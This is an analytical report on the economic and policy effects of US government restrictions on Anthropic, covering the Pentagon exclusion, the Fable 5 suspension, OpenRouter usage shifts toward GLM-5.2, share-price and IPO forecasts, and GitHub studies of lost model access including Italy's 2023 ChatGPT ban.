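Civilian agencies acted faster. Within days of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. Lin's preliminary injunction halted the order after 27 days, so agencies had little time to make lasting replacements. Even so, one of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model.

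### What the Pentagon gained

Whether the switch made the Pentagon safer depends on which danger it wanted to avoid. If the danger was hidden flaws or a sabotaged update, moving work from Claude to Gemini or Grok would achieve little, because the other suppliers' models were about as risky as Claude. The government itself conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models.

If the danger was that a supplier would limit lawful operations, switching suppliers probably helped. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI may be a partial exception, since it had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was describing a rival that had just announced its own Pentagon deal. Other developers' models can also refuse requests, so a contract without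 limits does not guarantee that a model will comply.

The Pentagon also said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Using several suppliers makes it easier to cope when one fails or refuses, but the Pentagon could have added the others without dropping Claude.

The government could also have stopped buying Claude without designating Anthropic a security risk. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Government lawyers replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that existing rules seemed able to handle it. If she was right, the designation gave little more protection than simply changing suppliers would have. Its main additional effect may be to discourage other companies from insisting on similar limits.

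The exclusion also had drawbacks for the Pentagon and its contractors. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the six-month transition suggests that the Pentagon could not replace it immediately. The trade associations said contractors had to redesign products they sold to the government, and also reported terminated contracts and disrupted work. Counting the workflows that were moved does not show whether the replacements perform as well as Claude.

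### The government's continued use of Mythos

On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the company announced it would deploy an early version of Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It later gave government partners access. Around the same time, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use the model and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

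The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing Claude. The appeals court had refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Federal agencies were also among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, two weeks after the export-control letter. In late August, Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas.

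An agency's use of Mythos to look for software flaws is compatible with the fear that Claude might refuse a task in combat, because the agency can try another tool if Mythos refuses. It is much harder to reconcile with the fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own models, since an agency that believed this would have little reason to let Mythos search its systems for weaknesses.

### Anthropic's business during the exclusion

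Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent. It put the possible loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so it expected most of the damage to come from other customers. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with questions and worries about the government's actions.

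Yet Anthropic's valuation rose to close to $1 trillion by June, when the company was presenting itself to investors as the leader in AI for businesses. Government lawyers cited the higher valuation to argue that Anthropic did not need an injunction. Lin answered that the company had done well while her preliminary injunction was protecting it, so its success was little evidence of what would happen without one.

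Demand for AI was also rising for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's annual revenue grew from $10 billion to $37 billion, but would have reached $40 billion without the exclusion. The exclusion would then have cost the company $3 billion, even though revenue nearly quadrupled. The exclusion may instead have raised revenue, if the publicity attracted customers who admired Anthropic's stand.

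A valuation is an especially poor measure of the damage because it reflects expected profits from all customers over many years. A better test would compare spending on Claude by defence contractors with spending by similar firms without government work, before and after 27 February. Researchers could repeat the comparison around the appeals court's September ruling, which upheld the Pentagon's exclusion after months in which contractors could hope the courts would strike it down.

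## Usage and market data from the Fable suspension

GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, grew quickly, but daily usage figures give little reason to think that the suspension of Fable 5 was the main cause. The suspension had a clear beginning and end, so such figures should help to show where Fable 5's users went. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article of 2 July 2026, used figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and concluded that GLM-5.2 had taken market share from Anthropic. If the suspension caused that loss, an American security measure drove customers to a foreign model that no government can switch off.

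### Whose traffic OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account. A programmer can switch software from Claude to GLM-5.2 by changing the model's name in the code. OpenRouter passes on each request, counts the tokens and charges a fee of about 5 per cent.

OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who reaches a model another way, including people who use Claude's own app or subscribe to Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), businesses that buy access directly from a developer or through a cloud company, and anyone who runs downloaded weights. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) describes OpenRouter as a place where developers can switch models quickly and compare prices every day. A bank that must negotiate a contract and review a supplier's security can't switch that quickly, so OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate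 how fast AI customers in general respond to a ban.

The platform also handles little of the money that customers spend on AI. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter was earning $140 million a year in July 2026. At a 5 per cent fee, its customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year on all developers' models. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $67 billion a year, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. Even if every dollar spent through OpenRouter had gone to Anthropic, that would have been only about 4 per cent of the company's revenue.

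### How much share Anthropic lost

The article groups OpenRouter's models by developer and counts the tokens in users' prompts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June, so the second column covers both events. GLM is the model series of Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
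| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, and the article says most of that went to GLM. But Fable 5 launched in the second week, when many programmers were trying it. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points.

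Anthropic's token volume grew over the month. Its models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 launched, 5.95 trillion in launch week and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable. Volume in that last week was about 5 per cent lower than in launch week but over a fifth higher than before the launch.

Many Fable 5 users probably went back to Opus 4.8 or other older Anthropic models, which stayed on sale. Totals for a whole developer don't show this switching, because someone who moves from Fable 5 to Opus is still an Anthropic user.

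The article also calls Anthropic the only major developer that didn't share in the market's growth, which its own figures contradict. Over the four weeks, Google's share fell from 10.5 to 7.3 per cent and its volume fell from about 2.5 to 2.3 trillion tokens. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, lost 4.3 percentage points of share between launch week and the end of the month, more than Anthropic lost, although no government had suspended its models.

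### Why GLM-5.2 grew

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in stages, so published release dates range from 13 to 17 June. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reported at the time that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June and that the public could download the weights on 16 June. *Launch of GLM-5.2* (2026), a Hong Kong stock exchange notice dated 15 June and issued under Z.ai's listed name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, describes the model as already out and the open release as still to come. NVIDIA (2026) also gives 16 June for the weights. A Chinese news flash, *Intelligent Chart* (2026), dates the company's announcement of the open release to 17 June, possibly because it was already 17 June in Beijing when the files appeared.

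Z.ai used the suspension in its marketing. Its launch statement, *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (Zhipu, 2026), called the sudden restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable". The company opened access "at this special moment", 5:21 that night, and Anthropic had received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. the day before. Z.ai could not have trained a large model overnight in response, but it may have brought the launch forward.

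GLM-5.2 was also cheap. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, according to the blog post *Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), while Fable 5 cost $50. The post cites an estimate that GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for similar coding work. If that estimate compares only prices per token, a task would cost about 44 per cent as much with GLM-5.2 as with GPT-5.5, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens in a comparison where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. GLM-5.2 kept its full price advantage over Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which used about as many tokens as GLM-5.2.

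However, a low price does not explain the sudden rise. Z.ai charged the same for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1, according to SemiAnalysis, yet few people on OpenRouter had used GLM-5.1. The new model was much better than GLM-5.1. The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* reported that it reached second place on a front-end coding leaderboard, behind Fable 5, though one investor quoted in the article rated it below Opus 4.8 for coding in general.

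The daily figures are the best test of whether losing Fable 5 sent people to GLM. Anthropic switched the model off on the night of Friday 12 June. GLM-5.1 normally handled about 63 billion tokens a day, but handled 42 billion on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. So programmers did not turn to GLM in the first three days without Fable 5. Traffic to GLM models jumped to 262 billion tokens only on Tuesday 16 June, when GLM-5.2 first appeared in the OpenRouter figures, and reached 600 billion on Wednesday. Some programmers may have been waiting for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had announced on Saturday, but the increase looks more like the result of a popular launch than of people leaving Anthropic.

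Oddly, most of Tuesday's traffic went to the older GLM-5.1. Programming tools may have switched to it automatically when they could not reach GLM-5.2, or programmers may have tried both. The article had no logs to show which happened. By Friday, traffic to GLM-5.1 had fallen almost to its usual level.

### What the shares leave out

The weekly table lists GLM at zero for the first half of June because it omits GLM-5.1. The daily figures imply that GLM-5.1 had about 1.8 per cent of traffic in the first week and 1.3 per cent in the second. With both versions included, GLM had nearly 8 per cent in the week of 16 June and a little over 7 per cent the week after. Its share therefore rose by about 5.4 points over the month, instead of the 6.7 points implied by the weekly table, and stopped growing after the week of 16 June.

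Anthropic would have lost some share regardless of who GLM's new users were. If GLM had drawn evenly on every other developer, its rise from 1.8 to 7.2 per cent would have cut Anthropic's share by about 1 point. The suspension and all other causes would then account for only about half a point of the 1.5-point fall.

Even that may be an overstatement, because the earlier percentages seem to leave out some traffic that the later ones include. The eight developers' shares add up to almost 100 per cent in the first two weeks, which leaves almost nothing for GLM-5.1 or smaller developers, but to only 95 per cent in the last week. Anthropic's share of the eight developers' combined traffic fell from 19.1 to 18.5 per cent.

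Some of Fable 5's users may also have moved to OpenAI, whose share rose from 2.9 per cent in launch week to 4.5 per cent at the end of June, a gain about half as large as Anthropic's loss. Totals by developer cannot show whether those were the same users. To calculate a diversion ratio, a researcher would have to track which models individual accounts used after 12 June, if they had used Fable 5 before then. OpenRouter could probably do this with its own records.

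The users who did move to GLM-5.2 matter for the government's security aim. In a test by Semgrep, a security company, GLM-5.2 was better than Claude Code at finding software vulnerabilities. An attacker who downloaded it would have had a capable tool that nobody could cut off by suspending an account. But Claude Code can run several models, so the test does not show that GLM-5.2 matched Fable 5.

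### The longer shift to Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models were gaining share on OpenRouter well before the suspension. Asplund estimates that they rose from about 2 per cent of its usage in mid-2025 to more than half in 2026, with most of the growth since March. By the week of Fable 5's launch, Chinese companies made the platform's four most-used models (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

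The combined share of the Chinese developers in the June table fell only slightly, from 67 per cent in the week before Fable 5's launch to 66 per cent in the last week of June, or 69 per cent among the eight developers alone. GLM gained share, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost share. The three American developers together lost 3.6 percentage points, and Google accounted for most of that loss.

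New models often produce this kind of jump. Tunguz found that many programmers test a new model when it comes out, and that the lead among open models has changed several times. DeepSeek led early on, MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi then overtook it, and later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the order again. Chinese AI has also surged without a suspension. *Quantitative Analysis* cites figures from RAND, a research organisation, that put Chinese models' global market share at 3 per cent before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and 13 per cent two months later.

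If many GLM users had only been waiting for Fable 5 to come back, GLM's share should have fallen after 1 July. Asplund's figures, which run into August, put GLM-5.2 at about 570 billion tokens a day, or roughly 7 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. Its share in late June was similar, although the June figures count only prompts and the later ones may include replies. The steady share suggests that most users had chosen GLM-5.2 for its price and quality, but some may have switched because of the suspension and then seen no reason to switch back.

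Anthropic may itself have driven some customers away. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked opinion on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. Anger at the government peaked on 12 June, while distrust of Anthropic grew and had overtaken it by 2 July. On Hacker News, people called the new limits on subscribers' use of Fable 5 a bait and switch. But forum posts come from the most vocal programmers, so they are better evidence of mood than of spending.

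### Tokens and revenue

Token share overstates the commercial importance of cheap models. Opus's output price was $25 per million tokens, and GLM-5.2's was about 18 per cent of that. In the last week of June, Anthropic's models processed 2.6 times as many tokens as GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter. If every token had sold at those two prices, Anthropic's models would have earned about 15 times as much as GLM-5.2. Actual revenue also depends on prompt prices and on which Claude model each customer used, but the gap would still be large.

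OpenRouter's income shows the same effect. It charges a percentage of spending, so it earns less on cheap tokens. Asplund estimates that the shift to Chinese models helped cut its revenue per token by about 60 per cent. Programmers were replacing expensive models with cheaper ones for easy tasks. An AI developer could lose many tokens this way and still keep the difficult work, which customers pay most for.

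Anthropic's accounts show no obvious sign of a large loss. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Together with the 45 per cent growth that Wheatley reported for the third quarter, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The suspension took up the last 18 days of the second quarter, so any sales it directly prevented were small compared with the growth in the rest of that quarter. The research firm Forrester also expected a limited direct loss, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few businesses had built it into their work.

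Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Customers who left in June and stayed away could have contributed to the slowdown. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers other explanations: users disliked recent versions of Opus, Fable's handling of stored data caused problems, OpenAI released an impressive competitor, and AI use may dip in the summer. With so many possible causes, it is impossible to tell from a quarterly total how much revenue the suspension cost.

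Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed the June restrictions among government actions that could hurt its business, and warned investors of "significant reputational harm" if something similar happened. Companies are expected to list such risks at length in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers had left.

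### Z.ai's share price

Z.ai's shares rose 32.8 per cent on Monday 15 June (Chang, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*). That was the first trading day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, so either event could have caused the rise.

On 12 February, long before the suspension, Z.ai's shares closed 29 per cent higher after the company released GLM-5, according to *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026). If investors liked GLM-5 and the June model equally, the suspension added only about 4 percentage points to the June rise. They may not have liked them equally, and two launches are too few to measure an effect that small. But the February rise shows that a new model alone could produce most of the June one.

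Z.ai's shares kept rising, and its market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) on 22 June, according to Chang and Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*. By 24 June, the shares had roughly doubled from their price on the day Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. They had already risen about ninefold between the company's listing in January and that day, so the suspension cannot explain the earlier rise. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) gave two other reasons for the rise in Chinese AI shares: Beijing's measures to spread the use of AI and its plans to make it easier for AI companies to list.

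A higher share price could still help Z.ai compete by making it cheaper to raise money. The company was considering selling several billion dollars' worth of new shares, which could pay for computing power and researchers. Analysts disagreed about whether it would earn much from customers. JPMorgan expected its revenue to rise more than sixfold in 2026, while Bloomberg Intelligence expected the company to remain "deeply unprofitable". The bank Jefferies doubted that the suspension would bring Chinese laboratories meaningful revenue, since most businesses don't run open models themselves.

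### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June, so there was no stock price to show how investors reacted to the suspension of Fable 5. Forecasts of its listing are a partial substitute. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had estimated when Anthropic would go public and what it would be worth 90 days later, and it updated those forecasts during the suspension and again afterwards (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). FutureSearch thought each range in this table had an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome.

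| Forecast | Before the suspension | 18 June | After the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate of listing date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of the range | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Middle estimate of market value | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of the range | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

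The suspension hardly changed FutureSearch's middle estimates and mainly led it to rate bad outcomes as more likely. FutureSearch reasoned that a dispute with the government could delay regulators' review of the prospectus, and it cut its estimate of the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. It dropped most of this pessimism when Fable 5 returned. These are one forecaster's judgements, and other events also affected them. FutureSearch attributed the small rise in its middle valuation to the successful listing of the rocket company SpaceX.

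Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), about four weeks before the middle date of FutureSearch's forecast, 15 December. The shares began trading the next day and closed at just over $97, up 17 per cent, even as American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The suspension therefore did not delay the listing past the date FutureSearch had forecast before the suspension. Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have listed earlier, or at a higher price, without the suspension.

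Reports of Anthropic's value conflict. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at the higher closing price. These figures imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares, respectively. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and investors have a right to receive later. Either way, Anthropic was worth more than the $965 billion at which investors had valued it in May (*Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). FutureSearch's forecast cannot be scored until February 2027, 90 days after the listing.

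### What foreign buyers said and did

The suspension gave foreign governments a reason to want AI that the US government cannot switch off. Officials often use the term "sovereign AI" when a country develops or controls its own models and computing centres. According to Gordon, institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

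The public reaction was quick. Bruno Retailleau, a French politician, called the suspension a "wake-up call" for Europe. Sung Kim, founder of the AI company Upstage, said South Korea should become as self-reliant as possible. Upstage would benefit if the country spent more on its own models, and the government was already backing a competition to develop them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expected companies and governments to look at models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Chinese developers.

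These are statements and predictions, and neither Gordon nor The Next Web reported a contract or new budget resulting from them. Gordon wrote four days after the shutdown, when few governments could have signed anything. Japan's response suggests that a government can lose one American model without turning away from American suppliers, since Japan indicated that it might use OpenAI's technology to strengthen its cyber defences. Ten days later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, so choosing OpenAI would have left Japan exposed to the same risk.

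Keeping a second model ready was cheaper for private buyers than replacing Anthropic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advised businesses to consider export controls when choosing AI suppliers. Poe Zhao, quoted by Reuters, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with programmers sending some requests to GLM-5.2 and the rest to other models. A company that did this might spend almost as much on Claude as before and still lose less if Claude became unavailable again.

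Government purchasing records would be better evidence of a lasting shift than statements or token counts. If a foreign ministry cancelled an American contract after 12 June and gave the suspension as its reason, that would be strong evidence that the suspension had lost American companies business. A larger budget for sovereign AI would be weaker evidence, because governments were already promoting sovereign AI before Fable 5 existed.

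## Natural experiments on losing access to a model

OpenRouter's totals could not show whether people who lost Fable 5 switched to another Claude model or to a rival. Public records on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, are better evidence because they show the activity of individual people. Researchers have used them to study the suspension of Fable 5 and Italy's earlier four-week ban on ChatGPT, in 2023.

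### Programmers who lost Fable 5

A programmer who wants to change a project's code on GitHub opens a "pull request", and someone who controls the project accepts the change by merging it. Claude Code can add a line to the pull request naming the model that helped. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used these lines to find 297 people who worked with Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 people who used Opus 4.8 and had no pull requests naming Fable 5.

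The first group stopped using Fable 5 almost at once. Of their pull requests that credited Claude, 82.3 per cent named Fable 5 before the suspension and 0.9 per cent during it. Opus 4.8 was named in 74.6 per cent during the suspension. It picked up at least 70 per cent of the share that Fable 5 lost, assuming that it already had all of the remaining share before 12 June. This figure resembles a diversion ratio, but it covers only work credited to Claude, so it leaves out anyone who switched to a rival's tool.

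After access returned, Fable 5's share recovered only to 26.9 per cent. Anthropic was limiting how much subscribers could use it and had released another new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that most people had found they didn't need Fable 5. More than a quarter of the group's pull requests in those two weeks also came from one programmer, whose pull requests credited Claude without naming a model. Without them, Fable 5's share would have been about 37 per cent.

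Hua then compared how the two groups' success changed over time, counting a pull request as successful if someone merged it within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may be zero. People with access used Fable 5 for only some of their work. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect for pull requests written with Fable 5 is 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

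Other calculations gave estimates between −0.1 and +3.7 points. Only one estimate was statistically significant, and it could be due to chance because so many were tried.

The result also fits what happened when programmers moved to newer Claude models by choice. Across five such upgrades in 2026, involving 1,208 people, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Weekly merged pull requests, which Hua measured across six upgrades, rose by 2.4 per cent (−4.9 to +10.2). Yet the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old ones on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the same test.

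### Why the merge rate may miss a real loss

Almost all the pull requests were merged, whichever model people used. The first group's merge rate during the suspension was about 92 per cent, so no model could have raised it by more than about 8 points. An effect of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would mean that about half of the pull requests that failed without Fable 5 would have been merged with it. The study therefore rules out a large effect on ordinary work, but not on the few difficult pull requests.

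A merge is also weak evidence of quality, because it mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, programmers merged 95 per cent themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request waited less than half an hour to be merged.

The merge rate also does not measure effort. If Opus 4.8 needed three attempts at something Fable 5 got right the first time, the programmer would spend longer on it but still merge the result. Pull request counts show no sign of such a slowdown. The affected programmers opened an average of 4.8 a day before Fable 5's launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. But Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts, so they do not show what would have happened without the suspension.

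Hua's explanation is that programmers mostly give AI tools tasks that the older model could already do. That seems likely, and it would mean the suspension did little harm to most users. But these people had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it. Someone who had spent months learning to trust it with harder work might have been harmed more.

The sample is narrow too. Only about 1 per cent of merged pull requests written with Claude Code include the model's name in their description. Of the 253 affected programmers who were active on GitHub during the suspension, only 84 opened any pull request that credited Claude. The other 169 may have moved to a rival, worked without AI, or used Claude without crediting it.

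One figure suggests that people in the affected group did not leave Claude in large numbers. Pull requests crediting Claude rose to 16.5 per cent of the group's total in the three days after Fable 5 launched, then fell during the suspension to 6.7 per cent, the same as before the launch. The suspension seems to have ended a burst of enthusiasm without reducing use of Claude below its earlier level. Some people may still have left, if others began crediting Claude more often.

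### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after finding a flaw that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. On 30 March, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of the personal data of people in Italy, much as it would order DeepSeek to do in 2025. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales. The company blocked users in Italy on 31 March.

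ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added age checks to keep out children under 13 and given people a way to object to the use of their data in training. The order succeeded in forcing a fix within a month.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) describes one of the authority's complaints, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The fix met this complaint only partly, because a right to object protects only the people who use it.

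*Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) found that opinions of the ban were mostly negative and that users helped one another get around it. Bertomeu, quoted in *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), complained that the regulator had acted without consulting anyone affected.

### Conflicting results for Italian programmers

Italians lost access to ChatGPT while programmers in neighbouring countries kept it, so the two groups can be compared. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and initially reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after they lost access.

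That figure covers only "releases", finished versions of software that other people can download, by users who listed an employer or another organisation on their profile. On a typical day, 2.4 per cent of these users published a release. Broader measures of their work did not change significantly, and neither did the work of users who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other problems). Less experienced users seemed to do slightly better without ChatGPT, possibly because its mistakes had been slowing them down. The economists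 cite a test in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that the ban cut Italians' output by 6.4 per cent. Output fell by about 15 per cent among the newest users, but did not change significantly among more experienced ones.

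The intervals in this table follow from the published standard errors.

| Study | What changed during the ban | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Releases by users with an organisation, first two working days | −50% | About −90% to −10% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Chance that a user produced anything on a given day | +0.6 points, from 23.1% | −0.9 to +2.1 |
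| Same | The same, for less experienced users | +1.9 points, from 23.4% | −0.2 to +4.0 |
| Same | Accepted pull requests, for less experienced users | +1.2 points, from 2.6% | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| Same | Chance that a user closed an issue on a given day | −0.5 points, from 1.4% | −0.9 to 0.0 |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Amount of code work, all four weeks | −6.4% | −10% to −2% |
| Same | Amount of code work, first week only | −8.7% | −14% to −3% |
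| Same | Use of new programming languages | −8.4% | −17% to +1% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing, since four days may be too short for the effects of losing a tool to appear. But they estimate a larger effect for the first week than for the whole ban, so the short window cannot be the main reason.

Part of the difference may come from what the two studies measured. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a person did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much. A programmer who went from ten changes a day to eight would show a decline only in Bonabi and colleagues' data. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky say they got similar results when they used counts.

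The groups also differ. Portugal is in one study, and Austria and Spain are in the other. Kreitmeir and Raschky call users "less experienced" if they joined GitHub in 2017 or later, which covers about half of their sample, whereas the novices in *Beyond Code* are the newest quarter. Both results for beginners could therefore be right if ChatGPT helped complete newcomers and hindered people with a few years' experience, but neither study tests this.

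Both results for beginners call for caution. The rise in accepted pull requests, though small in absolute terms, is nearly half of the starting level. Only some of these users can have relied on ChatGPT, so the effect on them would have to be even larger. The result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but something else may have changed in Italy that week.

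The 6.4 per cent fall is more believable, though probably somewhat too large. It is measured against the eight weeks before the ban, and Italian output was relatively high in early February and then declined. If only the last four weeks before the ban are used, the weekly figures in *Beyond Code* imply a fall of about 4 per cent. Together, the two studies most plausibly suggest a loss of a few per cent, but the evidence is too weak to show whether beginners gained or lost.

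Bonabi and colleagues also found that once ChatGPT came back, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6 per cent more than before the ban. They suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for this. But Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so access alone cannot explain the increase.

### Switching and circumvention in Italy

How much people lose from a ban depends on what else they can use, and the studies disagree about which chatbots Italians still had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard launched in Europe only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard, so Italians probably had no legal alternative of similar quality.

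They did have GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types. If many people had switched to it, the ban should have reduced output less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in those languages and 8.5 per cent in others. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did.

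Some Italians got round the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than the level Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent on one measure and barely changed on another.

These figures show a surge of interest, but they do not measure what share of ChatGPT's Italian users kept using it. They cover all internet users in Italy, and a person who searches for a tool may never use it. The evasion share in the harm formula, *e*, therefore remains unknown for Italy.

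In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi and colleagues checked whether evasion had distorted their results by looking at the first week alone, assuming that few people would have found a way round the ban by then. But searches peaked on the first working day, so evasion may have made even their first-week estimate smaller than the true effect of losing ChatGPT. This is less of a problem for judging the ban itself, because evasion is part of what happens when a government bans something.

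Evasion also weakened the order's privacy protection, because anyone who still used ChatGPT was sending data to OpenAI. None of the studies measures how much personal data the order kept from the company.

The suspension of Fable 5 was almost impossible to evade, because no customer in any country had access. Even the 0.9 per cent of pull requests that named Fable 5 during the suspension may contain code that people had written before it began.

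### Investors and financial analysts

To measure the Italian ban's effect on share prices, Bertomeu and colleagues compared 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to the others. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

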